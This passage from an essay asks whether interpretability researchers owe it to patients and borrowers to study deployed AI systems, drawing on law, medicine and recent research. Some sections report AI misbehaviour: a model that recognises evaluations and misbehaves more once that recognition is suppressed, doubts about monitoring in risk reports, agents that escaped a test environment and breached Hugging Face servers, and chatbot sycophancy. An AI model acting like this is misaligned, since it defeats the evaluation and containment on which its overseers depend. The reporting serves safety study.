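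The usual alternative is to keep the opaque model and build a simpler one to explain it. Rudin objects that if the simpler model matched the opaque one exactly, the court could use the simpler one instead. If it matches only 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong. Even a simple model that makes almost the same predictions may reach them by a different calculation. ProPublica journalists fitted a model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, since age and criminal history are correlated with race.

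This criticism applies only partly to mechanistic interpretability. A researcher who adds a steering vector is experimenting on the model itself. But a sparse autoencoder is partly a stand-in for the model, because it reproduces the model's activations imperfectly, and an explanation built from its features may leave out whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

Rudin suggests a law that would bar anyone from using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker law would make companies report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Either law would make the seller responsible for looking for an interpretable model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further, suggesting that high-stakes decisions may never need an opaque model.

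People could understand some opaque systems without an interpretability researcher. According to Rudin, the documentation for COMPAS suggests its formula would be understandable if the company published it.

### How far this works for language models

Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as age or prior arrests. But in conversation, patients can describe a faint in countless ways, and no short list of rules could produce a sensible response to each one.

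Some researchers have tried to build language models that are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which leaves far fewer connections to trace. They found compact circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the right kind of mark. But these models need much more computing power than ordinary ones to reach the same ability, and the tasks are much simpler than giving medical advice.

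A company therefore can't yet swap a leading chatbot for an equally capable model that is interpretable by design, but it can often replace the part that makes the decision. To renew a prescription, for example, a language model could question the patient and fill in a short form with the medicine, the dose, the date of the last check-up and any new symptoms. A published list of rules could then determine whether to renew the prescription or call a doctor. The model might still misunderstand an answer, but the patient could see the mistake on the form and correct it.

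This design is less useful when the decision depends on interpreting what someone says, as when a chatbot must judge from a person's description whether a faint was dangerous or harmless. In such cases, the choice is between an opaque model with other protections and no model. But if simple rules would work as well, a company that chooses an opaque model has little right to expect anyone else to spend time explaining it.

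### What European law requires of companies

In the EU's AI Act, providers are the companies that supply AI systems and deployers are the organisations that use them. Three of its articles are especially relevant to whether anyone understands a high-risk system.

| Article | Who must act | What the article requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and supply instructions covering its purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight |
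| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan |
| 86 | Deployer | Give people whom a decision significantly harms, if they ask, a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

None of these articles requires anyone to find out how a neural network computes its output. A provider can satisfy much of Article 13 by documenting what the system is for and how often it fails. Article 72 covers performance monitoring, which mostly concerns the system's behaviour. Under Article 86, a bank would have to tell a rejected borrower how it used a credit score and what mattered most in the decision. This duty is narrower than the moral right to explanation that Vredenburgh defends. Rudin complained that Europe's earlier data protection law left it unclear whether an explanation had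 to be faithful to the model, and the phrase "clear and meaningful" in Article 86 does not fully settle that question either.

Article 86 covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit, but it generally does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. If medical software misreads a patient's scan, the patient may need to rely on other laws for an explanation.

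Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Article 13 is among the postponed provisions. Articles 72 and 86 are in a later chapter, but the test for which systems are high-risk is also postponed, so these two articles arguably have little to apply to until those dates.

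The rule for older systems may matter more than the delay. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Separate rules apply to systems for public authorities. A company could sell a hiring program to private employers in November 2027 and avoid these duties for years by making no significant changes to its design. The law is therefore weakest for systems already in use, which are the ones researchers supposedly have a duty to study.

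Legislators also gave providers more freedom in how they monitor. Providers no longer have to follow a European Commission template for their monitoring plans, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

### How medicine monitors products after sale

Medicine has older rules of this kind, and some are stricter. In the EU, medical device makers must keep collecting safety evidence after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities. Since 2007, the US Food and Drug Administration has been able to order a company to run new studies of an approved drug when there are signs of a serious risk. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to collect data but doesn't give regulators a comparable power to order a particular study.

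But even these rules don't generally require a company to know how its product works. People took aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. A study of an approved drug usually measures how many patients it harms and which ones. If chatbots are like drugs, companies must measure failures and act on them, but need to study the model's internals only where this would help. There is more reason to study internals in chatbots, though, because a drug's chemistry stays the same, while a company can retrain a chatbot every few weeks. The chatbot may have changed by the time a long study of outcomes is finished.

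Duties on companies have not made outsiders unnecessary either. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after its own trial showed an increased risk of heart attacks and strokes. Cardiologists at the Cleveland Clinic had warned of the danger in 2001, which they could do because they had access to results from earlier trials. Outsiders seldom have comparable records of what happens to a chatbot's users.

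### The worry about ethics-washing

Outside research can also help a company avoid its responsibilities. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, which Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred colleagues at Stanford published in 2021, raises the worry that interpretability could serve to "ethics-wash" AI models. That is, a company could cite research on its model to claim an understanding it lacks.

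For example, a university team might find a direction in a medical chatbot's activations that is linked to sycophancy. The company could then advertise that independent scientists have studied how its chatbot responds to pressure. That would be true, but the company still wouldn't know why the chatbot told the fainting patient to rest, and a hospital that read the advertisement would be less likely to ask.

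Rudin gives an example of how such an impression can arise. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's answer. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Someone who sees only the husky map may conclude that the model recognises dogs sensibly, but the flute map shows that this is unjustified.

This worry is a better reason to be careful about publishing than to avoid studying systems in use. The danger is greatest when the company chooses the question, grants the access and controls what the researchers may publish. Researchers can reduce it by stating plainly what they didn't find out and by objecting in public if the company exaggerates. They can also publish findings that embarrass the company, since it can't easily use those to promote itself. Still, if their work makes a company less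 likely to investigate its own product, that offsets some of the good they do by finding faults.

### Researchers inside the companies

The view that companies have the duty and researchers don't is hardest to apply to in-house researchers, because they are part of the company. A company can only understand its chatbot through the people it employs or contracts. Those whose job is to study the chatbot have an obligation, which comes with that job, to do it properly.

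These researchers owe this duty to their employer, though, who could move them to toy networks at any time. It is less clear what they owe patients. American engineers' professional codes put the public's safety above the employer's wishes, but interpretability researchers have no licensing body or professional code. The clearest duty to patients arises when a researcher vouches for a product. Patients may then rely on the researcher's judgement, so the researcher owes them honesty about how much the company understands the product.

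In-house researchers also see things that outsiders can't. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company can't test a model in every situation, so it combines tests with observations of its models in actual use. The company found that models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated obeyed warnings more often in actual use than in comparable tests. Discovering this required records of both.

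These researchers may not be free to act on what they learn. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. It also lists weaknesses in this argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They had less faith in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.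 Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. To its credit, it did neither, but METR still published these criticisms with Anthropic's permission. Jurkovic and colleagues also relied entirely on the company's own report, so they could not check it against the underlying records.

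METR had much more access for its next assessment, including to a private version of the report and other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This time METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. Readers learned METR's main conclusions but had to take many of the reasons on trust.

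These reviewers are outsiders, and their subject was catastrophic risk, not errors in hospitals or banks. But employees also generally need their employer's permission to publish, and an employer that tolerates unwelcome conclusions may still withhold details that others need to check or use the work.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 is more direct evidence. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on monitoring the company's models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate after its agents escaped from a testing environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak said he was told that the reason for the dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his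 job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, the three warned that such abrupt dismissals were discouraging openness, and feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending the work of independent auditors.

OpenAI disputes this. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement from the company's research leaders, who say the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and the investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They also say OpenAI doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns, forgives good-faith mistakes and is finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. They give no further details,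 saying the company generally keeps employment matters private.

Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without seeing the evidence. On either account, though, the company decided what counted as mishandling information and punished it with dismissal. An in-house researcher who found a dangerous fault in a medical chatbot could face the same conflict, with a moral reason to warn patients and a contract that forbids it. Some secrecy is justified, because patients' conversations are private and details of a weakness could help attackers. But a company that alone decides what is secret can also hide information that is merely embarrassing.

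It is hard to tell how much the dismissals have discouraged other employees. The three researchers say that nearly 400 of their colleagues signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown, so open disagreement was common until recently. If employees have since become more cautious, there may be little record of what they chose not to say.

Researchers can also leave. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026, saying that AI companies were not nearly careful enough and needed a different culture. The blogger thezvi, a severe critic of the companies, quotes Robinson's explanation at length in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Resigning makes it easier for researchers to speak, but they lose the access that set them apart from outsiders.

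In-house researchers can therefore have a duty to investigate as far as their job allows, to report dangers to people who can act on them, and to refuse to claim that the company understands its systems better than it does, but not to publish everything or to make the company listen. The company has a duty not to punish researchers for fulfilling theirs.

### If the law requires explanations that nobody can give

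Those who think outside researchers have a duty can reply that laws alone are not enough. A legislature can order a bank to explain its model, but if no method produces a true explanation, the bank will break the law or offer a false one. On this view, the bank cannot meet its legal duty until researchers supply methods that work. Amodei gave a similar reason for not yet requiring companies to run interpretability tests.

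Missing technical work helped to delay companies' legal duties under the AI Act. Authorities presume that a high-risk system complies with the Act if it meets official technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and this was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026. By then the bodies had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. But standards also cover matters such as testing and record-keeping, and the briefing doesn't attribute the delay to a lack of interpretability methods.

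A bank that can't explain an opaque model can still comply by using a simpler model, leaving the decision to its staff or paying for the missing research. If someone can't repay a loan, their neighbours don't become liable for it, however rich those neighbours are. Likewise, the bank's difficulty gives researchers a reason to help, but the duty remains the bank's.

Researchers may still have a duty when developers, deployers and regulators neglect theirs, because people remain at risk. Philosophers disagree about how much people owe when others fail to do their part. Liam Murphy, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), argues that the duty to help others never requires more of us than it would if everyone did their share. This seems too lenient in some cases. If two children are drowning and one of two passers-by walks away, the other must save both if that would be easy. Similarly,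 a researcher who learns of a serious danger in a medical chatbot, and could easily investigate or report it, can't ignore it just because the company should have found it first.

This duty is much narrower than a general duty to study systems in use. It applies only when the danger is serious, those responsible aren't dealing with it and the researcher can help without much sacrifice.

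## The case for choosing models by what they can teach, whatever their use

Many interpretability researchers don't choose what to study based on who uses it. A two-layer network that nobody uses may teach more than a medical chatbot if someone can fully explain how it works, just as geneticists learned a lot about human heredity from fruit flies. Between December 2025 and June 2026, researchers published four accounts of how to choose what to study, and none makes use in medicine or banking the deciding factor. The four accounts discuss what makes research good, not whether there is a duty to study systems in use, so a further argument is needed to show that researchers who ignore the medical chatbot do nothing wrong.

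### Curiosity

David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, defends research without a practical aim in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). He gives the example of the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, who by 1600 were grinding lenses for spectacles, which did an enormous amount of good. In 1609 Galileo used Murano glass to build a telescope, showed the Venetian senate distant ships and had his salary doubled. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, for no practical purpose, and found moons around Jupiter. Bau thinks AI gives researchers a similar opening, because people now have a second example of intelligence and can inspect every calculation in it. He thinks questions about what thinking, belief and meaning are can become scientific questions, and he urges researchers to pursue them even without a practical reason.

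*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) takes Bau's point to be that nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. His essay claims only that Galileo could never have guessed what he would see. The broader claim would count against the duty, because if researchers couldn't tell which studies were more likely to be useful, they would have no reason to choose the chatbot that patients use. But they can sometimes tell. Someone who wants to know why a medical chatbot gives in to patients will probably learn more from that chatbot than from a network that plays board games.

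Galileo also had good lenses because other people needed spectacles. One reader of Bau's essay pointed out that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he hoped to shed light on the great scientific disputes of his time. Bau agreed that some questions are more important than others and revised the essay. He thinks the most important interpretability research helps people keep understanding the world as AI spreads, and that researchers do too little of it. He doesn't rank curiosity first even among his own lab's aims. So he is defending room for curiosity, and an imperfect duty to study systems in use would leave that room.

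### Systems that don't exist yet

Bau was responding to Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which had just stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) attributes the change to disappointing progress. The researchers now look for problems that must be solved for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, to turn out well. They choose the problems that suit their skills, and they want their work to be useful within about ten years.

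AGI doesn't exist yet, so the DeepMind team tests its methods on current models. Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The model had misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but largely because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The DeepMind team treats the result mainly as evidence about which methods will work on more capable successors.

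This view ranks research by its consequences, as Singer's principle does, but it counts mainly the harm that far more capable systems might do. Someone who defends the duty by counting harms therefore can't answer it just by pointing to the fainting patient. Suppose a year's work on a medical chatbot would save ten lives, while a year's work on detecting deception would lower the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by one in 100,000. The expected number of lives saved is the same, but nobody can estimate the second probability to within a factor of a hundred, so reasonable people will choose differently. A defender who starts from the right to an explanation has a stronger reply, because a rejected borrower's claim to one doesn't weaken when a larger danger appears elsewhere, although that claim is against the bank rather than against researchers.

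Google DeepMind distinguishes its approach from "applied interpretability", which takes a real present-day task as the goal. The team admires some of this work and thinks it teaches researchers a lot about practical realities, but in its own projects a present-day task is only a stand-in for a future one. A researcher who studies sycophancy in a medical chatbot as practice for future systems can stop once the method works, but one who owes something to the chatbot's patients can't, because the company still has to fix the chatbot.

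The two researchers might not differ much in their choice of models. The DeepMind team recommends studying deception and other worrying behaviour in deployed models. It holds projects to a higher standard if they use toy networks, very small language models such as GPT-2 Small, or models deliberately trained to misbehave, because their quirks may not generalise. On this point the team is closer to those who believe in a duty to study systems in use than to Bau.

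One reader replied that people who make the most important discoveries cannot predict how those discoveries will be used. Newton and Darwin could hardly have foreseen how mechanics and evolution would change the world, and a ten-year deadline would not have helped them. The team agrees that some researchers should work this way, but suspects that too many already follow their curiosity. It suggests that they explore freely for about two weeks, then look for an objective task to show that they have learned something. Newton and Darwin are also a biased sample, since few people remember the curious researchers who found nothing.

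### Complete understanding of a small model

Leo Gao, whose group at OpenAI trained the sparse models with traceable circuits, thinks it is too early to give up on understanding models completely. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao compares partial methods to finding a software bug by printing messages from the program. Each experiment gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a debugger shows at once which assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects AGI to look very different from current models, and wants knowledge that will outlast them because a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning.

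Gao would start with small models and work upwards, because nobody can come close to completely understanding a leading chatbot. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Attention heads are the components that move information from one word's position to another. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The next goal might be a fully interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, which could teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

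But Gao acknowledges that this comparison somewhat favors the new work, because the group built its models to be interpretable, while the 2022 team studied an existing model as it was. Gao only guesses that the method will extend to existing models, and concedes that full understanding may be impossible. One reader was sure that it is impossible, since AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than a human mind could hold, but still wanted some researchers to try.

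If Gao is right, studying small models now may be the only way to get a chatbot that anyone truly understands, but the fainting patient needs help sooner, and people are already consulting chatbots that nobody truly understands. A duty to try to understand systems in use doesn't require complete understanding. Researchers could fulfil it by finding out which of the possible faults makes the chatbot give in, so that the company could repair it.

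### How a behaviour arises in training

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, object to starting with finished models. Their title comes from film-making, where a crew may leave mistakes made during shooting for the editors to fix. AI developers similarly train a model, notice that it misbehaves and patch it. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men in response to prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the bias remained in the model.

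Biderman and colleagues want interpretability researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour, instead of the usual question of why it gave a particular output. In the fainting case, researchers would look for the stage of training at which the chatbot learned to give in, and for the data it learned this from. Biderman and colleagues would judge progress by whether researchers can first predict a property before training ends, then intervene while a bad habit is forming, and finally design training that reliably produces the property they want. An explanation of the training process can apply to every model it produces, while an explanation of one chatbot's weights may apply only to that chatbot.

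Such research needs copies of a model saved throughout training, and preferably the training data too. Companies rarely publish these for their products, so outside researchers have to use models released for research. Biderman and colleagues also think the field already pays too much attention to finished products. They complain that companies' needs and fears about advanced AI have pushed mechanistic interpretability towards "compliance-style accounts of why a finished model produced a given output". On this view, a duty to study systems in use would make the imbalance worse.

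They accept that patches are often necessary in the short term, and say that a science of training would supplement safeguards, not replace them. This concession is significant because patients who consult a chatbot this year can benefit only from a patch, while a better understanding of training would help the users of a later model.

### Disagreements among the four

These positions conflict with one another as much as with the duty. Gao would spend years on small models that the DeepMind team considers too artificial for most purposes. Gao measures progress partly by how much of a model's behaviour a circuit explains, but the team would judge that work, like any other, by whether it helps with a practical task. Biderman and colleagues could object to both that even a perfect description of a finished network doesn't explain why it turned out that way. Bau doesn't require any of these measures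 of progress.

All four arguments support the view that a researcher may have excellent reasons to study a model that no hospital uses. But each gives a reason for a kind of research to exist, which is weaker than a reason for every researcher to do it. Someone could accept all four and still hold that the field as a whole must make sure somebody examines medical chatbots.

### Judging research by what people can do with it

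Orgad and colleagues come closer to supporting the duty. They call interpretability research actionable if it leads someone to a decision outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. They assess this by how precisely the research specifies an action and how well the action has been tested. A method for editing a false fact out of a model, with measurements of the side effects, scores high on both criteria, while a remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low.

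Advocates of actionable interpretability want researchers to name a problem, an audience and an action, and to test the action themselves in realistic settings. Few papers now meet this standard. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough.

This falls short of a duty to study systems in use. By "realistic", Orgad and colleagues mean large models and data that wasn't made up for the experiment. A large open-weight model would qualify even if no hospital had bought it. A study of a deployed chatbot, on the other hand, may help nobody if its main result is that two layers interact, since neither a doctor nor a developer could do much with that. Orgad and colleagues also say that not all work must be immediately useful, and that exploratory research is essential. The burden they place on the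 research community is to reward useful work and agree on ways of measuring usefulness.

Fazl Barez and Naomi Saphra co-wrote both this paper and the one by Biderman and colleagues, so at least two researchers see no contradiction between studying training and asking that research lead to action.

### Induction heads, the best case for transfer

All of these researchers except Bau depend on transfer, the extent to which a finding about one model holds for another. The DeepMind team needs methods to carry over from current models to AGI, Gao needs lessons from small models to hold for large ones, and Biderman and colleagues need their theories to hold across training runs. If transfer were perfect, researchers could study whichever model was most convenient, and the fainting patient would lose nothing. If findings didn't transfer at all, only a study of that very chatbot would help the patient,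 and its findings might be out of date as soon as the company retrained the chatbot.

The most successful example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a medical record mentions "Dr Patel" and "Dr" appears again, an induction head finds the word that followed the first "Dr" and makes "Patel" more likely to come next. In 2021, Anthropic researchers described these heads in networks with only two layers. The next year they reported them in models of up to 13 billion parameters, though the evidence that the heads caused the larger models to learn from examples in a prompt was mostly correlational.

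The discovery also influenced the design of a new architecture. State-space models read text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size, while transformers look back at every earlier word. According to Orgad and colleagues, older state-space models lacked a mechanism like the induction head, and this directly influenced the design of Mamba, published in 2023, which adjusts what it keeps in its summary according to the text it is reading. Research on toy networks with no users therefore had a practical result within about two years. But the result was a more capable architecture, not a safer product for patients, and one success doesn't show how often such research is useful.

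Later work mostly confirms that induction heads are common. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports them in all eight of the small open models it examined. In one of these models, though, disabling a different component in the same layer damaged copying more than disabling the strongest induction head did. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), disabling all the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on an artificial prediction task. A model of 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that transformers that gain layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly depend on induction heads more than an ordinary transformer does.

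Biderman and colleagues also count induction heads as a success, but they cite evidence that models rely on these heads less for a task once the models have memorised it in their weights.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) explains why findings about induction heads might generalise unusually well across models. Induction heads work directly on sequences of words, and looking for repetition is an obvious way to get better at predicting text, which is what language models are trained to do. Other findings may lack these advantages. Trott argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a finding generalises, or even what it means for two models to have the "same" circuit. Two circuits might match in what they do, when they appear in training, which layers they occupy, how they connect to other parts of the model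 or what weights they have, and a claim can hold in some of these senses but not others.

Trott tested this on a simpler component, heads that attend to the preceding word. The test used four sizes of the Pythia research models, each trained nine times from different random starting points. The heads consistently appeared after about two billion words or word fragments of training, but their position in the model varied more than their timing. The largest model had only 410 million parameters.

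Giving in to a patient is a much more abstract behaviour than repeating a name, and it may not have the same cause in every chatbot.

### Circuits that fail on the next example

Most of researchers' evidence also comes from a narrow range of models, mainly image networks and text models in the BERT and GPT families. Biderman and colleagues note that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in training. Orgad and colleagues add that many mechanistic studies of language models look only at how a model predicts the next token (a word or word fragment). A chatbot's advice to a patient, by contrast, may run to hundreds of tokens.

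Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that even within one model, a circuit may not explain slightly different examples of the same task. They wrote 32 variants of four simple tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and looked for a circuit for each variant in up to three models. Then they disabled everything outside the circuit and measured how much of the full model's performance remained. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with the circuit disabled too.

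Only 43 of the 136 pairs of variants had circuits that each worked on the other variant's examples. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in seven neither did. The 43 included all nine pairs for continuing a repeated sequence, the task that induction heads perform. In a harder task, the model reads a list of objects and the boxes that hold them, then has to say what is in one box. In one model, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. If an explanation that works for the first item on a list can fail for the eighth, a researcher can't assume that an explanation of how a chatbot handles fainting also covers chest pain.

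### Carrying tools between models in 2026

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, ran the most extensive test of transfer so far. They tested all 110 ordered pairs of 11 open models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each pair, they ran both models on the same prompts and fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's. They then built a tool in the first model, converted it with the map and used it in the second.

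One tool was a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones, which they found by using 50 questions with known answers. Another was a probe that tells positive film reviews from negative ones. They measured recovery, the share of the benefit of the second model's own tool that the carried tool provides:

recovery = (result with carried tool − result with no tool) / (result with own tool − result with no tool).

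If a model picks the right answer 50% of the time without help, 70% with its own tool and 65% with the one carried over, recovery is 75%.

Recovery depended heavily on the prompts used to fit the map. The table shows recovery for the correctness tool on two sets of questions, and plain accuracy for the review probe. The models' own review probes averaged 89.5%.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Science questions | Questions about common misconceptions | Accuracy on reviews |
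|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions from nine subjects | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus similar material to the test's from other sources | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| The same ordinary questions, plus the test's own kind of material | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |

The ordinary questions already included 600 from the science set, but these helped little because the map was trained only on questions, while the tool takes a question followed by a possible answer. The added prompts did not need labels marking which answers were right.

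Armstrong and colleagues explain the pattern with a coverage score *c*, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the map's prompts vary in the direction that the tool uses. If the two models' activations correspond linearly, the angle θ between the carried tool and the second model's own tool satisfies, on average over noise,

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − *c*²),

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the tool and the pair of models. With full coverage the angle is zero. On the science questions, the extra prompts raised average coverage from 0.58 to 0.83. In the most favourable case, where κ is 1, this tightens the limit on the angle from about 55 degrees to about 34.

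These results support studying convenient models, but they cover only simple tools. Armstrong and colleagues did not test circuits or sparse autoencoder features. They used the correctness and review tools only to read activations, but a third tool, which makes models refuse requests, did change behaviour after transfer.

A probe can detect information that has little effect on a model's answers. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) trained probes on one model to predict when it would answer correctly, then applied them to others. The probes were right 66% of the time, slightly better than always predicting the more common outcome. But when the researchers removed the shared information from the models' activations, only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers changed, so the models apparently made little use of it.

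Usama and Chang also compared how 14 models represent the same 800 problems internally, on a scale where 1 means identical arrangements. Similarity averaged 0.875 in the layers before the point where a probe could tell whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after it. They infer that findings about how models process a question should transfer better than findings about how they produce an answer. That would be a problem for research on sycophancy if the chatbot represents the danger of a faint much as other models do, but gives in through a process specific to it. However, the measure isn't a reliable guide to transfer. Untrained networks with random weights scored higher than trained ones, and Armstrong and colleagues carried their correctness tool between models even though it reads activations three-quarters of the way through the network.

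Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, got worse results with directions meant to reduce misaligned behaviour. Within a single model, most of them clearly beat random and unrelated directions. But in all six transfers between model families in the control experiments, at least one kind of control direction had at least half the effect of the real one. In one transfer, from a Qwen model to a Llama model, the count of misaligned responses fell from 79 in 115 to 33. Without the controls, this would look like a success. Armstrong and colleagues would suspect poor coverage in cases like this, but they tested different tools, so that explanation is a guess.

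### Steering vectors and models built for study

Steering vectors can also fail when the task changes but the model doesn't. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which vectors worked on average but did nothing, or made things worse, for some inputs. They also worked less well when prompts differed from those used to build them. A vector that made a chatbot respond firmly to reports of fainting might therefore do little when a patient calls fainting a "funny turn".

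A newer paper, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), partly qualifies this. It concerns vectors that make a model more likely to admit in its written reasoning that it used a hint. In one model, a vector built from one kind of hint or set of questions worked about as well on the others. Its effect depended instead on where the experimenters applied it. In a second model, vectors from every set of questions worked on one set, but steering was unreliable on the rest. So a researcher may be able to build a vector from almost any hints or questions, but can't tell whether it works on patients' questions without testing it on them.

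Findings from models built for research may also fail to carry over to models in use. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tests four interpretability techniques on 61 models trained to have known quirks. Even when models showed the same quirk equally strongly, the techniques revealed it much more easily in some than in others that had learned it through different training methods or data. A method that finds sycophancy in a specially trained model may therefore miss it in a commercial chatbot that became sycophantic in some other way.

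Transfer between models works well enough, then, for some outside researchers to help patients without studying the chatbot those patients use. A university team could find a direction linked to sycophancy in an open-weight model, and the chatbot's developer could try to transfer it to the chatbot. This would require the chatbot's activations and prompts like those patients write, which the developer has and the university team usually lacks. Testing whether the direction still works need not take much computing power, since Armstrong and colleagues ran all their experiments on two graphics cards. But if the developer never runs that test, nobody will know whether the university's finding applies to the chatbot that told the patient to rest.

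## Whether looking inside a system in use tells more than testing it

A hospital can test how often a chatbot gives in to frightened patients by hiring actors to play them. If such tests protect patients as well as studying the chatbot's activations would, a duty to understand the chatbot has little point. Several philosophers and doctors think good testing is enough, at least in medicine, and they are right about some systems that hospitals already use. But tests don't catch everything, and researchers have sometimes found things inside a model that its answers had not shown.

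### Medicines that worked before anyone could explain them

The philosopher Alex John London gave the best-known argument for testing in 2019. London cites aspirin and lithium. Doctors have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, although nobody is sure why it works. Doctors can justify giving such drugs by their results, and London thinks AI should meet the same standard. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) quote London's warning that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something in return for lost accuracy.

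London also points out that doctors have harmed patients by acting on plausible explanations. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning. Trials later showed that the theory was false. A doctor who found an AI model's reasoning persuasive could make a similar mistake.

The model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk looks like a counterexample, since its accuracy figures did not reveal the danger. London replies that the model had correctly learned who was likely to die under the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who could safely receive less care. London would therefore limit an AI system to the exact decisions for which studies have shown it to be accurate, compare it with usual care in trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking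 it after release. Such a trial would probably have exposed the asthma rule, but perhaps only after some patients had gone without intensive care, whereas reading the rule put nobody at risk.

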